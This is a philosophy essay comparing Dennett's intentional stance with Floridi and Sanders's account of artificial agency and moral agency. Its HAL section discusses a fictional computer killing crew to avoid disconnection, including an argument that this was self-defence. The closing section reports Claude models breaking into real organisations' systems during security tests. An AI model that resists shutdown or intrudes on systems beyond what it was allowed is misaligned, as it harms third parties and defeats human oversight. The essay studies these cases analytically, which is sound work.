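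For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the areas and tested it on the third. Weaker models did much worse, gave different answers to equivalent questions, and often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when the question took the form of a bet. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers combined.

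This is good evidence that the strong models' answers fit together as beliefs and decisions should. A harder test would be a comparison with a predictor that used the patient's record but not the model's other answers. If that predictor did as well, an observer could predict the decisions from the patient's apparent risk, without mentioning the model's beliefs.

Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then give probabilities. About half the variation in those probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model had followed, although its weights never changed. An observer who wants good predictions should therefore often ascribe a belief to a particular conversation rather than to the weights.

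### The look-up table

All these tests, apart from the attempt to read a map inside the model, judge a system by what it does or would do. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that such behaviour can't be enough for intelligence. Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time. He imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation short enough to fit in that time. After each message from the judge, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would answer as an intelligent person would, but only by looking up its replies. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

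Elsewhere, Block similarly argues that the same series of motions might be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on its mental cause. A video would record the same values of the observables either way.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Even if a conversation had only a hundred words, with ten sensible choices for each, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So when something converses well, we can safely assume that it isn't using such a table, and we can still treat conversation as evidence of intelligence. But this reply doesn't justify defining intelligence by conversation, because a definition must also be correct for machines that are possible only in principle.

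The philosopher James Moor's reading of the Turing test relies on this difference. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* explains that Moor treats passing the test as inductive evidence, which later discoveries can outweigh. If we open the machine and find a lookup table, we can withdraw our conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often present Block's machine as a knockdown objection to the test, by which they mean the claim that passing is logically sufficient for having a mind.

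Dennett can't simply adopt Moor's reply, because he holds that having a belief is nothing more than being predictable in the right way. The table is as predictable as the person it imitates, and an observer who knew about it would still find it easier to ask what a sensible person would say than to search 10¹⁰⁰ entries, so it qualifies as an intentional system. Block describes functionalists who accept this kind of result. They say that finding unexpected machinery in a close friend's head would be no reason to think the friend unintelligent, provided the machinery made no difference to what the friend did or might do. Dennett's definition commits him to much the same answer, at least about belief.

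The formal versions have the same problem. McGregor and colleagues represent only outward behaviour, so the table and the person get exactly the same interpretations. Orseau and colleagues' method would favour describing the table as an agent, since "it wants to pass as human" is far shorter than the table itself. They similarly say that the part of the Go program AlphaGo that chooses moves without searching ahead merely reacts to the board, but that its goal is much easier to state than its weights. Even the causal test cannot distinguish the table from the person if the experimenter can inform the machine of changes only through the conversation, because the table already contains a suitable reply to every such message.

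Dennett's definition gives no reason to attribute the beliefs to the people who wrote the table instead of the machine when predictions about the machine itself succeed. One might still defend Dennett this way, because the writers had to work out a sensible reply to every possible remark, and would have written different replies if the world had been different. Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat suggests this defence, since they count a simple device and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

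The table is less of a problem for Floridi and Sanders, because they never claimed that an agent is intelligent or has beliefs. If we observe only the conversation, the table is interactive, and it may seem adaptable because its replies depend on what the judge has already said. It would also be autonomous if a clock we couldn't see sometimes made it break a silence. Once we can see the table, we can see that it follows one fixed rule, so it stops being an agent for the same reason that MENACE does when its boxes are open.

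But a language model with visible weights also follows one fixed rule, so it fails in the same way. At that level, Floridi and Sanders's criteria don't distinguish a program that works out its replies from one that looks them up in a list. We could add observables that show the difference, such as how many conversations the system stores, but none of the three criteria depends on them.

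## Whether the agency found is really there

When we can see inside MENACE's boxes, Floridi and Sanders no longer count the machine as an agent. Dennett thinks that even complete knowledge of a system's inner workings would give us no reason to stop ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In *True Believers* he tested this view on human beings by imagining observers who understand us as well as an engineer understands a thermostat.

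### The Martian predictors

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this case as an objection. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle could predict, days ahead, which ink marks will appear on the paper tape that reports the Dow Jones share index, without supposing that anybody wants to buy or sell. If the intentional stance is only a shortcut for people who can't do the physics, the Martians have no use for it. Whether we have beliefs would then seem to depend on how clever our observers are.

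Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. Not knowing this is like studying one spark plug in detail without realising that the engine would run just as well with a different one.

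Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating everything that happens on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision. To a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic.

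But a Martian with unlimited powers of calculation could also work out what would have happened if the stockbroker had moved in any other way, and list all the movements that lead to the same trade. It would then know every fact about the particles that Dennett mentions, and lack only the idea that the movements on its list are all ways of ordering 500 shares. So Dennett's case for calling the pattern objective has to rest on the fact that those movements have the same effect, however anyone describes them.

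Floridi and Sanders would treat the Martians differently. At a level of abstraction that lists every particle, people follow fixed laws, so the reasoning about MENACE implies that they are neither adaptable nor agents at that level. They are still agents at more familiar levels. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) warns against letting a detailed level overrule the others. If tracing an artificial agent's behaviour to its designer showed that it wasn't a moral agent, neuroscience might one day show that nobody is. People therefore still count as agents on both accounts, but only Dennett's implies that the Martians have overlooked anything.

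In *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2018), beim Graben points out that observers of one physical system are already in something like the Martians' position. The physicists Snezhko and Aranson floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres joined into snake-like chains that swam about, picked up loose spheres and then swam faster. Aranson joked that one of the chains had a very bad temper, even though physicists completely understand the forces involved.

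Beim Graben takes the example to show that people can adopt the intentional stance even when they know the physics. That is true, but Dennett also requires the stance to give us predictions we lacked. We can predict about as much from "it picks up the spheres it runs into" as from "it is hungry". The swimmers are good evidence that people readily ascribe desires, but much weaker evidence that those desires correspond to anything a Martian predicting from physics alone could miss.

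### What makes a pattern real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what it means for a pattern to be there whether or not anybody notices it. He starts from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, on which a series is random if the shortest way of specifying it is about as long as the series itself. A series has a pattern, then, if some description of it is shorter than a full listing. Take these 64 digits:

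11110000 11110000 11010000 11110000 11110000 11110001 11110000 11110000

Listing them takes 64 bits, one for each digit. But nearly all of them follow the rule "four ones, then four zeros", and only the 19th and 48th digits break it. Suppose we agree with somebody to send such a series as a block of eight digits to repeat (8 bits), the number of exceptions (4 bits), and the position of each exception (6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64). This series then takes

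8 + 4 + (2 × 6) = 24 bits.

Each further exception adds 6 bits, so a series with eight exceptions would take 60 bits and one with nine would take 66, which is more than a full listing. The series with nine exceptions still has a pattern, though, because a better code can describe it in fewer bits than the listing. There are about 27.5 billion ways to choose nine positions out of 64. If we number them all and send only the number of the right one, the positions take 35 bits and the whole description takes 47. Dennett says that a pattern is real if a more efficient description exists, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

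We can't get around this by agreeing to call this series "Alf" and sending only the name. A general method needs a name for every possible series of 64 digits, so the names would need 64 bits as well.

Dennett's example is a set of six pictures, each made of 900 black and white dots. The same program printed five black bars in all of them but added different amounts of random noise. In most of the pictures the bars are easy to see. In the noisiest, there are so many exceptions that describing the picture as bars plus exceptions is no shorter than listing every dot. Dennett is reluctant to say that this picture contains the bars, even though he knows that the program started with them. Whether a picture contains a pattern depends on its dots, so looking inside the program can't establish a pattern that the dots lack.

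He allows that people differ in which patterns they can detect. If we rewrote the dots as a string of letters and numbers, we might not see the bars, and creatures with other senses might see patterns we never could. Expert chess players remember a position from a real game much better than one with the pieces placed at random, while a beginner finds both equally hard. In each case the pattern was there before anyone could recognise it.

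### A chess player with nothing hidden

To connect patterns with beliefs, Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick of a clock, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick. If two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. This rule determines everything that happens, and an observer can see every cell.

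Some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that changes shape and, after four ticks, reappears one square further along a diagonal. One could in principle build a computer from such parts and run a chess program on it. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-copying computer of this kind would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide if each cell were one millimetre across.

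Someone who could read the chess program's moves could predict them by asking what a good player would do, while anyone else would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. If the program also learned from its games, Floridi and Sanders could count it as an agent at the level of a tournament, but not at the level of the cells. For Dennett, the cells contain a chess player either way.

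However, the argument now relies on the intentional stance reducing calculation, which Dennett also calls "compression", rather than shortening a description. The starting position of the cells and Conway's rule already fully describe everything that will ever happen on the grid. Talk of beliefs can't shorten that description, because it leaves out most of the detail. The Martians don't mind how much they have to calculate, so by the definition that worked for the dots, it isn't obvious that they are missing a pattern.

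We can repair the argument by changing what we are trying to describe. Suppose the record contains only the chess moves. Describing ten trillion cells is now far too long a way to specify it, but the intentional stance does well. Dennett says that it can usually rule out ninety per cent of the legal moves. Narrowing the options to a tenth saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per move, which is about 133 bits over forty moves. We must subtract the bits needed to list the blunders and to explain what makes a move good, but we only have to give the explanation once, however many games there are.

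The pattern is therefore real in the record of moves, and somebody has to choose that record. Dennett says we can discern the pattern of belief in behaviour, but "behaviour" could mean chess moves, finger movements or the state of every cell. We need a list of observables to say which, so Dennett's realism depends on something very like a level of abstraction.

### A mild realism

Dennett had often compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith considered centres of gravity useful fictions, since the Earth and the Moon do not really attract each other as two points, and complained that Dennett wanted beliefs to be more than that. Fred Dretske considered centres of gravity perfectly real. Dennett responded with another point, the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he had ever lost, which is as well defined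 as a centre of gravity but useless. If centres of gravity deserve to be called real, it is because they help us describe real forces. Dennett wants to say the same of beliefs, since talking about beliefs helps us describe the complicated ways in which people are disposed to act.

This realism is mild because it doesn't require each belief to be a separate thing in the head, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor's did. Fodor thought the pattern we see in people's behaviour is the blurred effect of a much cleaner pattern in their brains, where beliefs are stored as formulas in an inner language. Dennett's program for printing bars worked this way, starting with perfect bars and then adding noise.

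But Dennett produced similar bars by nearly the reverse process. He scattered black dots around five centres so that they thinned out gradually, with no edges. A program then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. After many rounds, fairly sharp bars appeared. A clear pattern in behaviour therefore doesn't prove that there is an equally clear one inside. Dennett suspects that language sharpens our beliefs in a similar way, because we have to put them into definite words. He claims only to have shown that Fodor's view goes further than the evidence, not to have refuted it.

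Many readers have thought that this is still instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only useful devices for making predictions. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage in which Dennett sketches an emerging consensus that there are strictly speaking no beliefs or desires, although we can't in practice do without the words. The 1971 essay also gives this impression, because it defines intentional systems without saying that they really have beliefs. But by 1981 Dennett was saying that any system the stance predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Ten years later he declined to say whether his view was a kind of realism or instrumentalism, and thought the view clearer than either label.

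There is good reason to think the pattern itself is more than a device, because it helps us predict behaviour. Astrologers find patterns in human affairs too, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on them, only by selling them to others. Beliefs also make a testable difference. A "Free Lunch" sign should draw a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by would understand it, and changing what the sign means to people should affect the crowd more than changing the colour of its letters. If so, we can alter what people do by altering what they believe. Dennett is a realist about this regularity, and the charge of instrumentalism fits him only if "belief" has to mean an item in the head.

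### What people think about robots' beliefs

People who say that a robot vacuum cleaner "wants to go to the kitchen" might be realists, instrumentalists or neither. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) examines how researchers study such remarks. Most use questionnaires that show pictures of a robot doing something and ask participants to choose between a description that mentions mental states and one that doesn't. Datteri criticizes these methods on philosophical grounds and does not report a new experiment.

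A participant's choice is weak evidence of whether they think the mental state exists. One person might choose "it wants to recharge" because they think the vacuum cleaner has desires. Another might be playing along, as people do with cartoon characters, and a third might mean only that the robot has a routine for low batteries. All three would get the same score. Arguably, only the first has ascribed a desire to the robot, because sincerely ascribing something means thinking it is there. In that case, the questionnaire measures how many people are willing to use the word "wants" rather than how many ascribe desires.

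An observer might not be able to tell the participants apart by watching them use the robot either. All three expect it to head for its docking station in the kitchen, and would move a bin that was in its way.

Datteri mainly objects that the questionnaires leave out half of the intentional stance, the assumption that the system will act rationally. A pedestrian might think that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting people, but still hesitate at a crossing because they doubt it will act rationally. It is also possible to assume rationality without supposing that the system has any desires. In the psychologist John Anderson's "rational analysis", for example, researchers work out what behaviour would best achieve a system's goal, given its environment and limitations.

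This matters for realism because, on Dennett's account, the evidence for a robot's beliefs is the success of predictions that assume it is rational. People who describe a robot in mental terms without assuming it is rational don't test the account, no matter how many of them there are. Even if every participant denied that the robot had beliefs, that wouldn't count against Dennett, because people can use a pattern successfully while being wrong about it.

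### Rival patterns

A pattern can count as real even if its description saves only a few bits, and the same data can contain several real patterns. Suppose the fifth digit in our blocks of eight is 0 in four blocks and 1 in the other four, in no particular order, while all the other digits follow the rule. We could describe the series as either 11110000 or 11111000 repeated, with four exceptions in each case. Each description takes 36 bits, so both patterns are real. But they differ in which digits count as noise and in the predicted fifth digit of the next block.

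Dennett accepts the same consequence for people. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree and predict her behaviour equally well overall, but Brown's implies that she will decide to kill herself and Jones's does not. If she does, Brown was right on that occasion, but Jones may have been right on others, such as whether she would order steak or lobster. Both had always expected some failures. Dennett holds that if neither can find a pattern in these failures that would improve their account, nothing deeper determines which account gives Ella's real beliefs.

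Donald Davidson thought such rivalry was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett considers this a poor analogy because the two temperature scales never lead to different predictions, and he concludes that he is less of a realist than Davidson.

It is hard to believe that there was no fact about what Ella intended. One might expect a closer look at her last moments to settle the matter in Brown's favour, and Dennett agrees that the evidence would point that way by the end. But he says that to predict the outcome earlier, both interpreters would have had to study details they had chosen to ignore, and so give up the intentional stance. This explains why the two accounts could continue to predict equally well. It gives less reason to think that the ignored details have no bearing on what Ella really wanted, unless we already accept that beliefs and desires are only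 what the stance can find.

Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella wants, but both treat her as somebody who acts on her beliefs and desires. Their disagreement therefore matters less to the question of agency than a tie between an intentional account and a purely mechanical one would. Those two kinds of account were nearly tied for Orseau and colleagues' triangle while it was still moving straight along the corridor. If further evidence never favored either account, and both were equally short and easy to use, Dennett's view would give us no reason to say that the system really was an agent or that it wasn't.

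### Pluralism without relativism

Floridi and Sanders also expect one system to have several good descriptions, and call their position "pluralism without relativism". They deny that stating our level of abstraction is enough to justify a description. We can rank levels by how well they cohere with one another, how fully they use the same data, and how well they meet our needs for explanation and prediction. It makes no sense to ask in general how a thatched cottage compares with a Tuscan villa, but once we decide to compare their building materials, an answer can be right or wrong.

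Floridi and Sanders call a related view "realism without descriptivism". It is realist because the data limit which models we can build, and a model that conflicts with the data has to change. It is "without descriptivism" because even a successful model doesn't reveal the system's intrinsic nature. They say that we design models rather than discover or invent them, and that we understand the system only through these models.

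Floridi and Sanders compare a set of linked levels of abstraction to a crossword. When the answers interlock, few other solutions are possible, but we still can't be certain that ours is the one the setter had in mind. The comparison suggests a stronger realism than they want, because a crossword has a setter with a solution. If systems are like that, they have a nature that our models may or may not match, and we only lack a way to check. Floridi and Sanders' conclusion is about what we can know, so it doesn't show that there is no further fact about what a system is.

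### Whether anything is left when we remove the purpose

If we rank levels of abstraction partly by how well they serve our needs, agency might depend on those needs. Floridi and Sanders' claim that most things are not agents at any level seems to prevent this. Being an agent at some level would then be a real difference between systems, regardless of what anyone wanted to know about them.

A rock is a good test of this claim. Suppose sunlight warms a pale rock, and over centuries rain wears away its surface and exposes darker stone, which warms faster. An observer records the sunlight, the rain and the rock's temperature for a thousand years, but not its colour. The rock responds to sunlight, so it is interactive. It keeps cooling through the night without new input, so it seems autonomous. After enough rain it responds differently to the same sunlight, so it seems adaptable. Floridi and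 Sanders can't easily object that this adaptability is too weak, because they count a pendulum slowed by air as adaptable.

They could say instead that the observer has chosen a bad level. If we add the rock's colour to the record, a single fixed rule predicts its temperature better than before. But adding the beads to the record of a tournament does the same for MENACE, which they still count as an agent when the beads are left out. They defend levels that hide a program's code by saying that most users have no access to it. That defence fails for the rock, since anyone who can take its temperature can also see its colour. So the distinction between MENACE and the rock here depends on what their observers can see, not on the systems themselves.

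Some facts about agency remain. At the level of a tournament, MENACE is adaptable, whatever anyone's reason for asking. It is also a fact that some levels serve a given purpose better than others. A player who wants to beat MENACE without opening its boxes needs a level that shows how its play changes. But there is no further fact about whether MENACE is an agent apart from any level. Floridi and Sanders would not regard this as a loss. When discussing how to compare episodes in the history of science, they advise, "do not ask absolute questions".

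Dennett also thinks purposes matter. In another of his examples, Jones bets on a simple pattern that is often wrong, while Brown bets on a complicated one that is wrong only five per cent of the time. Jones may still make more money, because the simple pattern is much quicker to use. Which pattern is better depends on how much errors cost and how much time is available. But both patterns were in the data before anyone bet, so the purpose only determines which one is better to use.

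This gives Dennett a fact that is independent of purpose, once we specify the data. It also explains why opening a machine affects his verdict less. Adding new observables to a record can't remove a regularity from the existing ones. If MENACE's results improved over a tournament, looking in the boxes doesn't change that, and a description of the improvement is still shorter than the list of results. Counting the beads gives us a second description, which predicts the next move more accurately.

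## What each account requires of an artificial moral agent

Floridi and Sanders call an action "morally qualifiable" if it can cause moral good or evil, and an agent is a moral agent if it is capable of such an action. MENACE can be an agent without raising any moral question, because usually nobody is better or worse off when it loses a game of noughts and crosses. Floridi and Sanders don't require a moral agent to intend or understand what it does. Dennett sets a much higher standard, because he wants to know when we could convict a machine of murder.

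### The hospital case

Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two agents, H and W, through a hospital security camera. Both keep track of a patient's health, adjust the room temperature on their own initiative, and revise their procedures when treatments succeed or fail. Then H kills the patient, or W cures her. One agent is human and the other is artificial, but Floridi and Sanders don't say which. They argue that if we can't tell the two apart, we should count the artificial one as a moral agent too.

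By itself this proves little, because the camera may not record the difference, just as a silent film can't show which of two people speaks French. Floridi and Sanders therefore consider whether H and W might differ in goals, intentional states, freedom or responsibility. Goals would not distinguish them, since both would have goals.

On intentional states, Floridi and Sanders repeat their doubts about access to an agent's mind. They add that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would still count human beings as moral agents under a description that left out all their feelings and intentions. This shows that consequentialism can identify moral agents without looking at their minds, but it won't persuade anyone who rejects consequentialism.

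Floridi and Sanders count an agent as free if it could have acted differently had it chosen differently. They argue that an artificial agent could have chosen differently because it is informed, interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Someone who thinks that choosing requires desires will object that this doesn't show the agent can choose.

Floridi and Sanders take the objection about responsibility most seriously, and concede that it would be ridiculous to blame a program. But they argue that we often identify the source of a good or evil action without blaming it. Parents morally evaluate what their children do long before the children are responsible for it. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both, so he was accountable for these evils but not responsible for them. Floridi and Sanders agree that responsibility requires the right intentional states,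 but deny that moral agency requires them too.

### A tolerance for mistakes

Floridi and Sanders judge whether a moral agent is good or evil using a threshold function, which turns the values of the observables into a single value. People set the maximum for this value, called the tolerance. According to *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

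For an email filter, they suggest using the percentage of messages that it misfiles. If it lets through *a* advertisements and blocks *b* genuine letters out of *n* messages, the function is

*f* = 100 × (*a* + *b*) / *n*.

Suppose we set the tolerance at 2 per cent. In a month with 1,000 messages, the filter lets through 15 advertisements and blocks 3 genuine letters. Then *f* is 1.8, and the filter is good.

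The definition requires *f* to stay within the tolerance at all times, which is difficult for a filter that is still learning. If we recalculate *f* after every message, one mistake among the first 49 takes it above 2 per cent, and the filter counts as evil however well it does later. We could avoid this by calculating *f* once a month or by ignoring a learning period. Floridi and Sanders allow a learning period in a similar case, where a company sells a version of MENACE as a computer game. They would call the program unethical only if it still lost after enough time to learn, because players would then find it too easy and the game might fail in the market.

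We also have to decide how much each mistake matters. If blocking a genuine letter is ten times as bad as letting through an advertisement, we should replace *b* with 10*b*. The same month's mail then gives a value of 4.5, which makes the filter evil. Floridi and Sanders say that people have to set the tolerance by ethical judgment, and the weights need the same judgment, but the filter doesn't have to understand either.

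### HAL and Deep Blue

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft. Two astronauts, Frank and Dave, discuss disconnecting it after it seems to malfunction. HAL kills Frank and three crew members who are in hibernation, and Dave then disconnects it. Dennett (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, considers whether HAL could be guilty of murder. (Floridi and Sanders cite the same essay under its 1997 title.)

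Murder requires *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. Dennett quotes a dictionary of philosophy in which this can be a purpose, a belief, or negligence, although the dictionary doesn't classify negligence as a mental state. The killer doesn't have to feel anything, since we don't excuse murderers for being cold-blooded.

Dennett thinks that computers already had simple purposes and beliefs. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the first game of their 1996 match. While Kasparov was attacking its king, Deep Blue captured a stray pawn, which its designers would never have dared to do. Dennett therefore credits Deep Blue with that win, just as he credits Kasparov, and not Kasparov's teachers, with winning the match.

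Dennett says such simple beliefs and desires do "not quite" amount to a guilty mind. It is hard to see what is missing if we consider only chess, because Deep Blue has no opportunity to do wrong there and can't even consider cheating. A human grandmaster might deserve blame for refusing to lose a game on purpose when losing would save a life, but Deep Blue has no information about human lives.

To be morally responsible, Deep Blue would need to know about the world outside chess and have at least a modest understanding of the human condition. It would also need to be a higher-order intentional system, with beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. In his 1996 draft of *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett traces this condition to his paper "Conditions of Personhood" (1976). Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice only because its designers built in that policy. It can't notice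 a bad habit in its own play, criticise it and change it.

HAL apparently can do this. It remarks that it has never seen anything quite like a certain fault, so it notices that the fault is new as well as reacting to it. It also complains that it can't put some suspicions out of its mind. When HAL declares its enthusiasm for the mission, it might be sincere or trying to save itself. Dennett thinks only a system capable of deceit could make such a declaration sincerely.

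Dennett considers whether the excuses we accept from people could apply to HAL, which might have been insane. If HAL had states that worked like emotions, directing its attention and setting its priorities, a fault or the strain of the mission could have unbalanced them, which would diminish its responsibility.

HAL might also have been brainwashed, since its makers trained it for the mission. Training can make people more or less responsible, and for Dennett this depends on whether they can still respond to reasons and new evidence. The only sign that HAL couldn't is that it made a mistake, although it was supposed to be infallible. Dennett gives this little weight, because a program that takes shortcuts through a huge number of possibilities must sometimes make mistakes.

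Duress is a different kind of excuse, because it depends on the agent being rational and having an overwhelmingly good reason to do harm. Imagining himself as HAL's lawyer, Dennett argues that disconnecting HAL was assault but not murder, since Dave removed its memory units without destroying them. But HAL may not have known that it could be reconnected, in which case it might have killed in self-defence. It may also have believed that the mission would fail without it. Dennett ends by asking what he would do if he thought the mission mattered more than anything else, and he never says whether HAL is guilty. Self-defence seems a poor excuse for killing three people in hibernation, so the defence for those killings would have to rest on the mission.

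Excuses make sense only for something that could have been guilty, so an insanity plea makes no sense for a thermostat. Floridi and Sanders likewise distinguish cases where holding an agent responsible would be unfair, perhaps because it lacked information, from cases where it would make no sense. They think holding one responsible makes no sense for any artificial agent. Dennett would agree about Deep Blue, but he treats HAL as something that could be guilty.

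### Comparing the verdicts

Floridi and Sanders also discuss dogs that search for missing people. They count such a dog as a moral agent because it often saves lives, but it is only playing a game and isn't responsible for the good it does. The table compares this case with the two computers.

| System | Floridi and Sanders | Dennett |
|---|---|---|
| HAL | Accountable for the deaths if it meets the criteria for agency, but not responsible | Could be responsible, but may have an excuse |
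| Deep Blue | Accountable for any good or harm its play causes, if it is an agent | Deserves credit for its win, but is not morally responsible |
| Rescue dog | Accountable for saving lives, but not responsible | An intentional system, but not morally responsible |

Dennett's essay does not discuss rescue dogs, so the verdict comes from applying his conditions to a new case. We can predict the dog's search by supposing it wants to find somebody. It may also want its handler to know where the person is, which would make it a higher-order intentional system. But Dennett treats higher-order intentionality as necessary but not sufficient for responsibility, and the dog doesn't understand what is at stake for the person it finds.

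The verdict on Deep Blue under Floridi and Sanders's account is also an inference. Dennett's story about the grandmaster shows that winning a chess game could lead to someone's death. Deep Blue can therefore perform an action that can cause evil, so if it is an agent, it is a moral agent. By this reasoning, almost all agents would be moral agents. Brey prefers to call artefacts with moral implications "moral factors", which acknowledges their importance without calling them agents.

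Much of the disagreement arises because Floridi and Sanders want to identify the source of a good or evil action, while Dennett wants to know who deserves credit or blame for it. We could use their account for the first question and Dennett's for the second, especially since Floridi and Sanders accept that responsibility requires intentional states and Dennett offers a way to find them.

The two accounts are not fully compatible, though. Floridi and Sanders hold that an agent can be responsible only if it is accountable, and that whether it is accountable depends on the level of abstraction. If HAL's code revealed a fixed rule behind everything it learned, then at the level of abstraction that includes the code, HAL would no longer be an agent and so could be neither accountable nor responsible. Dennett would still have every reason to ascribe to HAL beliefs about its own beliefs.

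The two accounts also suggest different attitudes to disconnecting HAL. Floridi and Sanders propose that we could sanction artificial agents that do evil by modifying them, isolating them from the network, or deleting them without a backup. Disconnecting HAL would be much like isolating it. In Dennett's defence of HAL, the same act is an assault on somebody who may be entitled to resist.

### Blaming a robot farmer

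In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people blame robots, which many philosophers think is absurd. They gave 513 people in the United States a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions the weather was dry, the pollution was severe and many people fell ill, while in others rain diluted the pollution and nobody fell ill.

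Each participant read one version and rated four things from 1 to 7. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in their ratings each factor explained, after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect.

| Rating | Who Jarvis was | Whether Jarvis knew | Whether people fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the action was | 0.1% | 18.9%* | 1.8%* |
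| How much blame Jarvis deserved | 3.8%* | 21.9%* | 0.2% |
| Whether Jarvis knew it would pollute the water | 0.9% | 57.4%* | 0.2% |
| Whether Jarvis wanted to pollute the water | 0.6% | 13.2%* | 0.0% |

Participants' judgments, including how wrong they thought the action was, depended much more on whether Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was human. Whether anybody fell ill only slightly affected how wrong they thought the action was. Floridi and Sanders's idea of an evil action depends on what the action can cause, so it is fairly different from what these participants meant by a wrong action.

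Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people ascribed knowledge to the robot only as a figure of speech. Participants rated how far they agreed that Jarvis knew, "knew" in quotation marks, had information, or was aware. If they were speaking figuratively about the robot, they should have favoured the cautious wordings more strongly for the robot than for the human, but there was no significant difference. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really ascribe mental states to robots.

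That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Participants could agree with all four wordings at once, and their ratings for the first two were almost perfectly correlated (0.97). More importantly, half of them had just read that Jarvis knew about the pollution. When they agreed that the robot knew, they may only have been accepting the story, as readers accept talking animals in a fable. They might not ascribe knowledge to a robot they had watched at work.

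Unexpectedly, participants blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when it harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible. The difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.078), so the result needs replication.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) used a similar fertiliser story and found that people ascribed more mental states and blame to an AI system when it seemed more sophisticated. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* describes a later study by the psychologist Minjoo Joo, which used real cases of wrongdoing by AI. Participants who saw the AI as having a more human mind blamed it more and the company less. This supports the link between ascribing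 a mind and assigning blame, but it doesn't replicate the unexpected result about harm.

### Break-ins by Claude models

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude language models broke into other organisations' computer systems. Each model was taking a security test with a fictional target and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 placed harmful software in a public repository and then got into a company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The other incidents involved an unreleased research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

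Floridi and Sanders's account applies easily if we observe only what each model received and did, and count changes in its approach as changes of rule. We could use the number of outside systems entered without permission as the threshold function and set the tolerance at zero. All four models violated that threshold, whatever they believed. Anthropic responded with closer monitoring and changes to training, which resemble the mildest of Floridi and Sanders's sanctions.

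But Anthropic can also see the models' weights, which stay fixed during a test. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues that a system with an unmodifiable table of instructions is not a moral agent from the designer's point of view, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. If fixed weights are like such a table, Anthropic is responsible for these break-ins, and perhaps so is the partner that built the tests.

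On Dennett's account, we would need to know what the models believed. In its first report, in July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real systems because they thought those systems were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation because it relied on what the models said they believed.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated. To test whether the model could have recognised that it was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received from other systems, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in its reasoning following only 1 per cent of its actions.

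The comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's bias. Anthropic asked the copies whether each output was real, whereas the original model often didn't consider the question in its reasoning. The copies also hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to suspect a simulation. But that reason should have weakened as evidence accumulated over Mythos 5's almost 1,900 actions. If the odds were initially 100 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new output was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, four independent outputs would shift the odds to 256 to 100 in favour of the real internet.

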